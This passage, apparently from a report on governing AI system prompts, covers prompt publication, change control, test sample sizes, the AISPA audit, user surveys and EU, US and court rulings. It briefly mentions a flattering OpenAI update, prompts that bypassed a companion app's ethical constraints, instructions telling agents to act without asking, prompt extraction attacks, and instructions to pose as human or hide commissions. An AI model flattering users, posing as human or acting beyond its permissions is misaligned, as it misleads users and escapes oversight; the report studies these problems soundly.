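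These details help, but a product name doesn't identify the prompt. xAI changed Grok 4's prompts within a week of its release, so a result for "Grok 4 Web" could come from either version. A card should give the prompt's full text or a version number that readers can use to find it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to include the system prompt in their model reports.

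### Is publishing the prompt enough?

Few providers publish their prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 3, examined nine companies and credited only Anthropic and xAI with any openness about the prompts of their deployed models. OpenAI is a partial exception because its public code includes the Codex prompt, as Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports.

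xAI's public collection seems to have fallen behind. The Index dates its last update to December 2025. It lists the same Grok prompts that the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) had listed in November, with none for Grok 4.20, although xAI published that model's card in April. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products.

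The collection was useful when xAI kept it current. In July 2025, people noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before giving its own. xAI told the model to rely on its own analysis and published the edit, so anyone could see what had changed.

Published text can also help establish responsibility. In January 2026, Grok's image tool caused a scandal by undressing people in pictures. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* found that xAI's published rules banned sexual material involving children but also told Grok to "assume good intent". The rules also said that the words "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily imply that someone was underage. Tech Policy Press' *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco* cites that line as evidence against the company. xAI had last updated the rules two months earlier, so publishing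 them gave critics evidence but did not get the line corrected in time.

Anthropic has published the system prompts of its web and mobile apps since August 2024. Willison had an AI agent turn them into a dated history and compared two versions. In the newer one, Anthropic had expanded the section on child safety, asked for shorter answers and added a warning about giving diet figures to people with disordered eating. By August 2026, the prompt for Claude Opus 5 also covered a dispute over the US government's suspension of two Anthropic models that June. It told Claude to confirm the facts, keep opinions out and refer people to Anthropic's statement. Instructions a company writes about itself invite suspicion, but anyone can read these because Anthropic publishes them.

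The archive leaves out the descriptions of the model's tools, which Willison considers arguably more important for people who want to get the most from the product. It also doesn't cover Anthropic's service for developers or Claude Code, so its readers could not have found the Claude Code word limit that hurt coding.

Developers have less information. In August 2025, Willison gave GPT-5 his own system prompt and found that the model still knew the date, which OpenAI must have inserted. A leaked version of the hidden text, which he thought was accurate, also set the default level of detail to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. If OpenAI lowered that number, the debt-advice firm's clients might get shorter explanations even though the firm had changed nothing.

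Even a complete, current archive may contain only templates. One of xAI's published files ends in ".j2", the usual extension for templates written for Jinja, a program that fills in blanks and can include or omit whole passages when a request arrives. A blank for today's date is harmless, but one for "additional instructions" could hold anything, and the published file wouldn't show what went into it. In July 2025, xAI's code added instructions that weren't in the public files. Publication is still useful, but it can't replace a log of the assembled prompt.

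### Change control that would have caught these edits

A provider should require two people other than the author to approve each edit. The software that loads the prompt has to enforce this, because xAI already had a review process in May 2025 and an employee got around it. Emergencies need an exception. One person on duty could restore the last approved version at any time, since others have already reviewed it. New wording, like OpenAI's on that Sunday night, should need immediate approval from at least one colleague and a full review the next day.

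Each approved prompt needs a version number that also covers the code that assembles it and the model that receives it. Otherwise a fault like the one in July could change the text without changing the number. If the provider returned the number with every answer, the debt-advice firm could log it and see whether bad advice began with a new version.

Anthropic now promises a broad set of tests on each model for every edit to Claude Code's prompt, along with tests that remove single lines. Small declines take many tests to detect. Suppose a model solves a share p₁ of tasks with the old prompt and p₂ with the new one. For an 80 percent chance of noticing the difference, and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the provider needs roughly this many tasks for each prompt:

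n ≈ 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 80 to 77 percent requires about 2,900 tasks, though fewer may be enough if both prompts are tested on the same tasks. Crude faults are much easier to find. If the May edit had affected 30 percent of unrelated questions, asking ten of them would have had a 97 percent chance of exposing it. Removing one line at a time can also miss the cause of a fault, because when two lines cause the same harm, removing either one may change nothing.

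After the tests, the provider should release the edit in stages. If xAI had given its July update to 1 percent of users first, far fewer people would have received the posts in those 16 hours. But fewer users will also make fewer complaints, so the provider must read a sample of the answers itself. It must also look for problems that users may like, as OpenAI learned when trial users enjoyed the flattery.

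The last step is a public log. The release software should write it automatically, because Willison judged xAI's manual updates inadequate. Each entry should contain the old and new wording, the reason for the change, the models affected and the test results. It could list the approvers' job titles and leave their names for auditors, since publishing a junior employee's name would mostly invite abuse. Some lines, such as those that help the model spot attackers, must stay secret for a while. The provider can publish a hash of those lines, which is a short code that is computed from the text and changes if anyone alters a word. When the provider later releases the text, outsiders can check that it matches the hash.

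Until providers do this, an operator has to watch for changes itself. The debt-advice firm could send its assistant the same 50 questions about rent arrears every morning. This test would almost certainly detect a change that made the assistant break the rent rule one time in ten, but on most days it would miss a change that made the assistant break the rule one time in a hundred.

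## Independent audits of prompts and of what they produce

Everyone who has checked the debt-advice firm's prompt so far works for the firm. An independent auditor could read it on behalf of the clients, who normally can't see it, but outsiders rarely get even basic documents about an AI product. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers had published agent-specific safety documents for only four of 30 leading AI agents.

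In July 2026, Lin and colleagues published an audit of the system prompts of 88 commercial products. They used their method, AISPA (Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance), to find instructions that protect users from the product or work against users. Most research on prompt security is instead about protecting the product from its users.

### How the AISPA audit worked

An AISPA auditor divides a prompt into short passages, usually single sentences, that each contain one instruction. The auditor skips instructions the product needs to function, such as one to save a user's preferences with a memory tool, but still counts any part of the same sentence that forbids saving sensitive data. The auditor labels each remaining instruction as protective or problematic under one or more of eight dimensions, which Lin and colleagues derived from safety guidelines and linked to articles of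 the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

The table applies the dimensions to instructions that a debt-advice firm might write.

| Dimension | Protective instruction | Problematic instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Tell clients that you are an AI | Say that you are a human adviser |
| Truthfulness | Admit when you are unsure of a rule | Promise a saving even if you have no figures |
| Privacy | Never ask for a full card number | Use details from old chats without telling the client |
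| Safe use of tools | Ask before sending a letter to a creditor | Assume a payment went through if no error appears |
| User agency | Let the client end the chat at any time | Keep steering the client back to the loan |
| Unsafe requests | Refuse to help forge a payslip | Do whatever a paying client asks |
| Harm prevention | Give a crisis line's number if a client mentions suicide | Change the subject if a client is distressed |
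| Fairness | Offer the same options to clients of every nationality | Assume that clients from poor areas won't repay |

The audit had three rounds. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 read every prompt once for each dimension and proposed labels, having been told to include doubtful cases. In the second, six trained annotators accepted, rejected or changed its proposals and added instructions it had missed. After a trial on 20 passages, in which their agreement score was 0.933 out of 1, each annotator worked alone on a share of the prompts. In the third, three experts settled the final labels together and kept a problematic label only if all three agreed.

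Lin and colleagues required unanimity because wrongly labeling an instruction as problematic could unfairly damage a product's reputation. As a result, the audit probably missed some bad instructions. If each expert recognized 90 percent of the bad instructions, and they judged independently, all three would agree on only 73 percent of them. The experts discussed the cases, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

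The reviewers also knew which company each prompt came from, since Claude received the company's name and the annotators' screen grouped prompts by company. Anthropic, which makes Claude, came out best, averaging 62.3 protective labels and 0.1 problematic ones per product. The use of human reviewers makes simple favoritism by Claude less likely, but hiding the names would have been an easy precaution.

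### What the audit found

Of the 88 products, 87 (98.9 percent) had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 (23.9 percent) had one in all eight dimensions. Fourteen of those 21 were general-purpose chatbots. Thirty-four products (38.6 percent) had at least one problematic instruction, usually alongside protective ones. The most common kind reduced users' control, often by telling a coding tool or agent to carry out its plan without asking first.

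The average number of protective labels rose from 15.0 in 2024 to 38.4 in 2025. But the prompts grew faster, from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000, so the number of labels per thousand characters fell from about 1.7 to at most 1.3. The share of products with a problematic instruction was 67 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 19 percent in the third and 29 percent in the fourth. Each quarter covers only a fraction of the 88 products, so a few prompts could account for much of the change.

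Counting protective instructions favors long prompts. The products with the worst balance of protective to problematic instructions all had prompts under four kilobytes, but a short prompt may leave out a protection because the model already learned it in training.

The experts classified 29 passages in 15 products as risky but not clearly problematic. These included instructions to imitate a human as closely as possible and instructions never to suggest ending the conversation. A lonely client might enjoy talking to such an assistant about her debts, but she might also put off calling her landlord.

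The paper's totals don't match. The abstract refers to 3,249 instructions, but the results contain 2,420 labels (2,346 protective and 74 problematic). Adding the 44 labels for risky passages still leaves a gap of 785. The figures in the results are safer to cite because the two categories sum to the total.

Lin and colleagues took the prompts from six public collections of leaked or published text. The maintainers said they extract a prompt several times to check that the model hasn't invented it. For 50 of the 88 prompts, Lin and colleagues found a version of the same product's prompt in another collection. Only 22 of these matched by more than 70 percent, though a poor match doesn't prove that a prompt is fake. For example, one copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt had 102,000 characters and another 237,000, because the longer copy included the model's tool definitions.

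Nobody outside the companies can confirm that these were the exact prompts in use. Products whose prompts leak may also differ from those whose prompts don't, so the 38.6 percent figure isn't an estimate for the whole industry. A small firm's debt-advice assistant, for example, would probably never appear in a collection of leaked prompts.

### Does a good prompt prove anything?

In August 2026, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, who had earlier warned of a "compliance illusion", took their argument to regulators in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*. They write that oversight based on prompts may certify what a developer intended rather than how the system performs. A company could write the prompt to please the regulator and shape the model's behavior by other means, such as fine-tuning.

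Even an honest company and its regulator may read the same prompt differently. An instruction to seek the truth, for example, might or might not require the model to cite sources, state its uncertainty or reject a false premise in a question. Neumann and colleagues still see value in a prompt's history, which can show who changed an instruction and why, and can expose a gap between a company's public promises and its practice.

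Their objection is strongest against AISPA's "protective" labels. The firm's rent rule might receive one, although some models break rules of this kind four times in ten. A "problematic" label is better evidence, because an instruction to conceal the firm's commission from clients is misconduct even if the model refuses to follow it.

Reading the text can miss misconduct too. Three experts who saw only the manager's instruction to recommend a certain lender might well not agree that it was problematic, because they would have to read the firm's contract to learn of the commission. AISPA labels instructions, and the firm's 500 sample conversations contain few, so a conversation in which the adviser puts the credit card before the rent could get no label even though the model may copy it.

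Lin and colleagues want independent auditors to review prompts in confidence before a product's release. Auditors would apply standard criteria, certify the prompts that pass, and send the developers of the rest a report on what to correct. The public could look up which products were certified. To answer the objection about intent, certification would also have to depend on behavioral tests. The certificate would have to name the exact versions of the prompt and the model, so that it lapsed when either changed.

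### Trade secrets, security and privacy

*Don’t Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) says that companies commonly cite trade secrets, privacy and security when they limit outsiders' access to AI systems. The debt-advice firm could cite all three. It paid advisers to write the conversations, which a competitor could copy. If it based them on real cases, a former client might recognize her own. Its rules may help an attacker work out which requests the system blocks.

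Secrecy often fails, which weakens the security argument. In their review of research on system prompts, Neumann and colleagues cite studies in which researchers extracted prompts from many models with consistently high success. Other studies found that defensive instructions prevented most leaks. A determined attacker may therefore obtain the text while clients and honest auditors can't. Secrecy still slows an attacker down, and an extracted copy may be incomplete, but the firm should assume its prompt will leak and keep passwords and clients' details out of it.

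Confidential review deals with most of these concerns, because the auditor can read everything without publishing it. But if the firm chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. A regulator or an industry body could assign auditors instead. Not every line of the prompt needs to be confidential, either. The firm can fairly protect its sample conversations, but it has no security reason to hide from clients that it earns a commission on the loans it recommends.

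### What users want to know

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) surveyed 109 people about system prompts after showing them real examples. About 89 percent wanted at least some transparency, including 21 percent who said it depended on the situation. One participant wanted to see the prompt when an AI gave advice that affects decisions, such as legal, medical or financial guidance, a category that includes debt advice.

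When asked which general arguments against publishing prompts were valid, 73 percent of participants accepted the security risk and 57 percent the risk of misuse. Most still wanted transparency, but only 27 percent preferred to see the full prompt, while 23 percent preferred a summary. Similarly, 79 percent wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8 percent wanted to edit it without restrictions. One participant worried that they couldn't predict how changes would affect the answers.

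The survey is small, and all participants spoke English. Many were enthusiasts, since 44 percent used AI at least daily. They also said what they would want, which may differ from what they would read. For example, a client about to lose her home is unlikely to study 60,000 tokens of sample conversations.

Neumann and colleagues suggest a short guide to the prompt's priorities, with the details available in the product's settings. The debt-advice firm could tell clients in a few sentences that the assistant puts rent before credit cards, that it sometimes recommends loans and that the firm earns a commission on them. Clients could understand this guide, but they would need an auditor to confirm that it matched the prompt.

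### Prompt Commons, a proposal for public bodies

A city government has less reason than a company to keep its prompts secret, because it has no competitors and its prompts can work like policy. If a clerk's prompt tells a model to favor parking over bus lanes when it summarizes residents' letters, the summaries will reflect a political choice that no one voted on. Mushkani (2026), in *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, proposes that public bodies and residents jointly maintain such prompts in a collection called Prompt Commons.

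Each prompt would have a version number, a record of changes and a note of who wrote it and which values it promotes. The collection could follow one of three sets of rules. Under open rules, any registered contributor may propose a prompt, and maintainers remove only spam and unsafe material. Under curated rules, a maintainer must approve each prompt, and a release must include prompts from a range of groups and places. Veto rules also let designated organizations block a prompt until the maintainers review their objection, which they must do within a fixed time.

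Mushkani tried this with community groups in a large North American city. Participants wrote 443 prompts about streets and public spaces, which Mushkani expanded to 3,317, partly by paraphrasing. One model then judged 50 short descriptions of planning disputes. It chose a compromise in 24 percent of cases with a single author's prompt and in 48 to 52 percent with prompts from the shared collection. Twelve raters from six social groups scored, on a seven-point scale, how acceptable the answers were to their own group. The average score was 4.35 for the single author's prompt, 4.92 under curated rules and 5.48 under veto rules.

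The pilot shows that the choice of prompts can change a public body's answers while the model stays the same, but not that the new answers were better. With only two raters per group, one person's taste could move a group's score considerably. A compromise also isn't always useful, since a debt client who asks what to pay first needs a definite answer.

The average time to correct a harmful answer fell from 30.5 hours under open rules to 5.6 under veto rules, but the incidents were invented to test the procedure. A real city would have to find people to handle the vetoes. Mushkani also warns that well-funded groups could take over the collection and that frequent vetoes could make prompts too cautious.

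Prompt Commons would let a public body publish the history of changes and vetoes while showing the text only to authorized reviewers. Mushkani would accept tighter limits if openness led to more successful attacks. The debt-advice firm could use the same arrangement to show outsiders that it changed its loan rules in April without giving them its sample conversations.

### Recording the system that the auditor tests

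An audit of both prompt text and behavior starts by recording the whole prompt stack, the settings and the dated version of the model. The record will usually lack the provider's own prompt text, so the auditor should at least note the date of each test.

Providers make it difficult to tell which version of a model is in use. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined public information from nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine gave their models versioned or dated names, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times.

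None of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the system answering requests was the one described in its safety documents. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports the same result for 13 model developers and hosting companies. It also describes tests in which behavior varied with the language, the hosting service and the date, but the testers couldn't tell what caused the differences.

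Auditors can check an open-weight model more directly by running the model the host says it uses and comparing its answers with those of the hosted version. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a statistical test for this, designed to work even if a dishonest host sends only some requests to a different model. A mismatch could come from further training, compressed weights or added text, and the test doesn't identify which. It also requires full access to the declared model, which rules out most of the models that firms rent.

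An auditor who works without the provider's permission may also face a legal obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that restricted benchmarking, or restricted competitive use in ways that could discourage outside tests. They propose legal protection for testing in the public interest.

### Testing with and without an instruction

Once the auditor has a fixed version of the prompt, they can use its text to decide what to test. The auditor runs the same questions with and without each important instruction and compares the results, as a provider can do with two versions of its own prompt.

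Suppose the assistant puts the credit card first in 15 percent of answers without the rent rule and in 1 percent with it. The rule lowers the error rate by 14 points, so the firm can show that it works. If the rate is 1 percent both ways, the rule adds nothing measurable, perhaps because the sample conversations already produce the same behavior. If the rate is 15 percent both ways, the rule doesn't reduce the errors, even though it looks reassuring.

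The same test measures how much harm a bad instruction does. If the assistant recommends the lender's loan in 5 percent of answers without the manager's line and 35 percent with it, the line adds about 300 loan recommendations per 1,000 answers, which an auditor wouldn't know from reading only the prompt.

The result holds only for the prompt in which the instruction was tested. According to Anthropic, for example, the word limit in Claude Code hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes". No auditor can test every combination, because a prompt with 80 rules has 3,160 pairs alone. The auditor should concentrate on the pairs that concern the most serious harms or seem to conflict.

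### Retesting after an edit

An audit result applies to the version the auditor tested. After an edit, the firm can rerun a fixed set of questions to look for unintended changes, along with a fresh set in case it has fitted the prompt too closely to the old ones. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends both sets and a simple measure of change between versions:

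D = P[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request, and gₜ(x) is the type of response that version t gives, such as answering, declining or passing the client to a person. If 12 of 300 requests get a different type of response after an edit, D is about 4 percent, and someone should read those 12. The changes may be improvements, or they may be due to chance, since a model can respond differently to the same request twice. The firm should therefore first run the old version twice to see how often the type of response changes without an edit.

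D would not detect the firm's worst mistake. An assistant that used to put rent first and now puts the credit card first still answers the question, so its type of response hasn't changed. *RADE* therefore pairs the measure with a separate check of whether the answers are correct.

### What 300 clean runs cost

Suppose the auditor asks 300 different questions about rent and credit cards, and the assistant gets every one right. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If it errs with probability p on each question, independently, the chance of 300 correct answers is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5 percent of the time is

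p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If an auditor finds no errors in 300 runs, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. (When there are no errors, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.) One error in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6 percent, and the auditor would need about 473 runs with only one error to bring it back to 1 percent.

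The runs must be independent and resemble what clients ask. Thirty questions repeated ten times each are much weaker evidence than 300 different ones. A clean result on ordinary questions is also not evidence of how the system handles a letter with a hidden instruction.

Earlier runs don't prove that an edited prompt is safe, so a firm that edits its prompt three times a week needs 900 new runs a week for this one behavior. Each run includes the firm's 60,000 tokens of examples, which brings the weekly input to 54 million tokens. On GPT-6.1 Sol, that input would cost $108 without caching, or about $5 if nearly all of it came from the cache. The answers would cost extra.

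Checking the answers takes far more work. Reading 900 answers at one minute each would take a person 15 hours a week. To check 20 behaviors as thoroughly, the firm would need 18,000 runs and 300 hours of reading a week, the work of seven or eight full-time employees. A second model could do most of the reading if people checked a sample of its verdicts.

A limit of 1 percent may be too high for a mistake that can make someone lose her home. If the assistant answers 1,000 such questions a day, it could give ten clients the wrong advice every day. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 runs without a mistake per edit, or 9,000 a week.

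The firm must also decide before the test what counts as a pass. If the true error rate is 1 percent, a manager who does the 300 runs up to five times has about a 22 percent chance of getting a set with no errors. The auditor should therefore see the failed sets too, just as it should see failed fine-tuning jobs.

The easiest way for the firm to reduce testing is to release edits less often. If it combines its three weekly edits into one release, it needs 300 runs for each behavior instead of 900, and it has to test the edits separately only if the combined version fails.

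## What laws require and what courts have decided

The debt-advice firm would commission such an audit by choice, because few official rules mention system prompts. Neumann and colleagues searched for policy documents that do and found eight, from the EU, the United States, Britain, Singapore and Australia. None binds a private firm that writes a prompt for its own clients. The firm still has legal duties, but they depend mostly on what its assistant is for and what it tells people.

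### System prompts in the EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on companies that train the most capable models. A company can show that it meets them by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. The report must include the system prompt and describe how the company wants the model to behave, including which instructions take priority and which topics it should refuse. Evaluators who test the model for serious risks also get the prompt when it is relevant to their tests.

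One model can have many system prompts, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI doesn't specify which one it means. Chan (2026) argues in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that a signatory must supply the prompts of all its own products that use the model, including its service for developers. Chan cites xAI's Grok 4, whose chat prompt had an instruction about political questions that the developers' version lacked. An official who saw only one of these prompts would misjudge what xAI was doing about manipulation.

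Chan thinks operators' prompts are probably not covered, because a provider can't foresee them when it releases a model. Chan's brief is not an official interpretation. OpenAI places its own text above the debt-advice firm's prompt, and the firm can't read that text. If Chan is right, the AI Office would see OpenAI's text but not the firm's prompt.

Neumann and colleagues criticize the Code for requiring no version numbers for prompts, no log of changes to them and no new evaluation after an edit. The Code has no such requirements specifically for prompts, but a signatory must update its report if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because the model's tendencies or access to tools have changed materially. Each update includes a dated log of changes to the report. If the signatory deliberately changed the model, it must finish the update before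 releasing the change.

A provider could argue that a new prompt doesn't change the model. The safety case also concerns large-scale dangers, mainly weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, major cyberattacks and mass manipulation. A prompt edit that only made a chatbot worse at debt advice wouldn't require an update.

The Code's rules on serious incidents affect prompts more directly. A signatory must report the chain of events behind an incident and analyze the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output. A system prompt is one of those inputs, so a provider must be able to reconstruct it to give a full account. Samwald and colleagues warn that such information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company learns of an incident, and want companies to set up record-keeping in advance.

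Signatories must also decide who inside the company is responsible for these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four jobs: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The Code recommends that executives such as the head of product own the risks and that someone who doesn't run that business monitor them. Under this arrangement, an executive would be responsible if a prompt edit created a large-scale risk. The Code lets the company decide who may make edits like the one someone at xAI made at three in the morning.

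### Prompt disclosure in US government purchasing

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet the requirement to be transparent about such judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents.

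Disclosure therefore only has to reveal any slant in a prompt, not prove that the prompt is neutral. But if a vendor gives the prompt to a purchasing officer, the person who uses the model may still be unable to see it.

The White House budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to request four things from every vendor: a usage policy, a summary document such as a model card, help for users and a way to report bad answers. System prompts are not on the list, but an agency may request them as additional information if its planned use of the model calls for them.

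The optional requests cover several layers of the prompt stack, including instructions added by a company that didn't build the model. If the debt-advice firm sold its assistant to a US agency, the agency could therefore ask for the assistant's rules. A vendor that refused to correct a violation could lose the contract and have to pay for removing the system. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, unless the budget office extends it.

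Neumann and colleagues object that system prompts appear in every group of optional requests except the one on evaluation, as if reading a prompt were enough. An agency can ask for the results of bias tests, but nobody has to show that the tests were run with the disclosed prompt. A footnote suggests that agencies consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds features or components, but a vendor could reasonably doubt that this includes rewording a sentence in a prompt. Hickok (2026), on the website Lawfare, also criticizes the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

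### Guidance in Britain, Singapore and Australia

Britain's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated in December 2025, advises public bodies to document their system prompts and make sure that operators understand how a system works in different situations. Neumann and colleagues also found two earlier British documents that warn about attackers bypassing system prompts. One of them, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, recommends that developers keep an audit log of prompt changes, which is more than the EU or US texts require.

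Singapore's draft *Starter Kit for Safety Testing of LLM-Based Applications*, from June 2025, proposes testing how a prompt affects an assistant's behavior, such as whether it discloses data or blocks too much. An Australian government agency has promised to control changes to the models, prompts and data sets in a trial of AI for evaluating procurement applications.

These texts cover different parts of the problem. A British public body could document its prompt carefully without measuring the prompt's effects, while a company in Singapore could run every proposed test and then edit its prompt the next day, so the results might no longer apply.

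### What "provider" and "deployer" mean in the AI Act

The AI Act uses the word "provider" more broadly than the AI industry does. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for private purposes. *Article 25* on artificialintelligenceact.eu quotes the first definition, and *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* on Springlex quotes the second.

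| Who | Industry term | Term in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, which trains the model | Provider | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| The firm, when it offers an assistant under its own name | Operator | Provider of an AI system |
| The firm, when it uses the assistant to advise clients | Operator | Deployer |
| A charity that uses the firm's finished assistant | Customer | Deployer |
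| The client | User | Neither |

An operator is therefore often legally a provider of the AI system, but not of the model inside it. System providers and model providers have very different duties, and a prompt can affect only the system provider's duties.

### Why a prompt can't make the firm a model provider

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the legal provider of the modified version. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines offer a rough test, which Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains:

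C(modification) > ⅓ · C(original)

Here C is the amount of computation used in training. If a company can't know or estimate the original figure, it uses a fixed threshold instead. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only exceptional cases will pass the test.

Writing a prompt involves no training, so the left side is zero, however long the prompt is. Fine-tuning on the firm's conversations would fall almost as far short. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, and the number of weights is the same on both sides. If a developer trained the original model on 15 trillion tokens, the firm would have to train on more than 5 trillion. Its 500 conversations contain 60,000 tokens, so it would have to train on them about 83 million times. Even then, the firm would have a model provider's duties only for its own modification,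 according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*.

The high computation threshold spares small companies from documenting models they didn't build. But computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed, since a tiny training file or a long prompt can override safety training. To cover such changes, the law has to regulate the product built on the model.

### How a prompt can change a system's purpose

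Anyone who changes the intended purpose of an existing AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of that system's provider under the AI Act, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. The high-risk uses listed in the Act include hiring, credit scoring and parts of education. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, arrange for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, a check of the system against the law's requirements.

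The amount of computation does not matter here. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool inserts a job description and a batch of résumés into a prompt template, and the model returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without changing the underlying technology.

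A prompt can give a system a new purpose, but it may not be the main evidence of that purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) refer to the provider's instructions for use, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. A system prompt might be part of the technical documentation, but the definition of a system's intended purpose doesn't mention it. A provider can't avoid high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms if its marketing promotes them. These guidelines are a draft and wouldn't bind courts even in final form. In May 2026, the Commission was still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

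Schnurr thinks it is unclear whether an employer becomes a high-risk provider when its personnel staff use a general assistant to summarize résumés but rank the candidates themselves. Article 25 also fits poorly when an agent drifts into a high-risk task on its own, because nobody decided to change its purpose.

Editing a high-risk system can count as a "substantial modification" and require a new assessment. In another of Schnurr's examples, a personnel department uses the vendor's own settings to change how a hiring tool weighs candidates and to lower the cutoff for its shortlist. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. A prompt edit raises the same problem. Whether a change counts as substantial depends largely on whether the provider anticipated that kind of change in its original assessment, so providers have a reason to describe routine edits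 as broadly as they can.

When an operator takes over as provider of a high-risk system, the original provider has to help. Since July 2026, Article 25 has stated that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. An operator gets little of this under OpenAI's or Anthropic's ordinary terms. However, the original provider doesn't have to give any of this help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Another paragraph of Article 25, which doesn't contain that exception, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing on information and technical access.

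### A tribunal holds Air Canada to its chatbot's answer

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the airline's chatbot to ask about flights after a grandmother's death. The chatbot told him that travelers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after their trip. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

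The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no duty to check one part of its website against another. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Other courts don't have to follow the decision.

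Lin and colleagues cite the case as an example of the consequences of poor prompt design, but the chatbot may not have had a system prompt. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal could decide the case without it. A client of the debt-advice firm who relied on wrong advice could make a similar argument without seeing the prompt.

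Warnings may protect the maker of a general chatbot better than they protect a company that offers advice. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court in May 2025 rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false answer from ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. The debt-advice firm's clients come for answers they can act on, so a similar warning would probably help the firm less.

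### The Shanghai prosecution

In September 2025, a district court in Shanghai found two developers of a companion app guilty of producing obscene material for profit. One got four years in prison and the other 18 months. The court found that they had "written and modified system prompts to bypass the ethical constraints" on the app (quoted by Lin and colleagues). The developers appealed, and a higher court in Shanghai opened a hearing in January 2026. Anyone who wants to rely on the conviction should check how the appeal ended.

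Lin and colleagues conclude from this case that "legal responsibility flows to whoever controls the system prompt". That conclusion is too broad, even if the conviction stands. The charge was a specific crime involving obscene content and a profit motive. The same people wrote the prompts and ran the app, so the court didn't have to decide who would be responsible if one company wrote the prompt and another sold the product. A Chinese trial court's judgment also sets no binding rule for later cases, in China or elsewhere.

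The case does support the narrower conclusion that a prompt can be evidence of what its author intended. Such evidence could hurt the debt-advice firm if its manager wrote an instruction to hide the commission on loans. It could help the firm if the prompt contained a sound rent rule and records showed that someone had tested it.

### American suits over chatbot design

In American lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, families have mainly challenged the product's design. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, concerned a 14-year-old boy who had grown attached to characters on a companion app. In May 2025, the judge let most of his mother's claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about ideas expressed in its conversations.

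Under that distinction, a company's instruction to keep users talking would look more like a design choice than an opinion, though the judge didn't rule on such an instruction. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court determined whether the design caused the boy's death. Lin and colleagues nevertheless state as fact that the chatbot lacked crisis detection and encouraged him.

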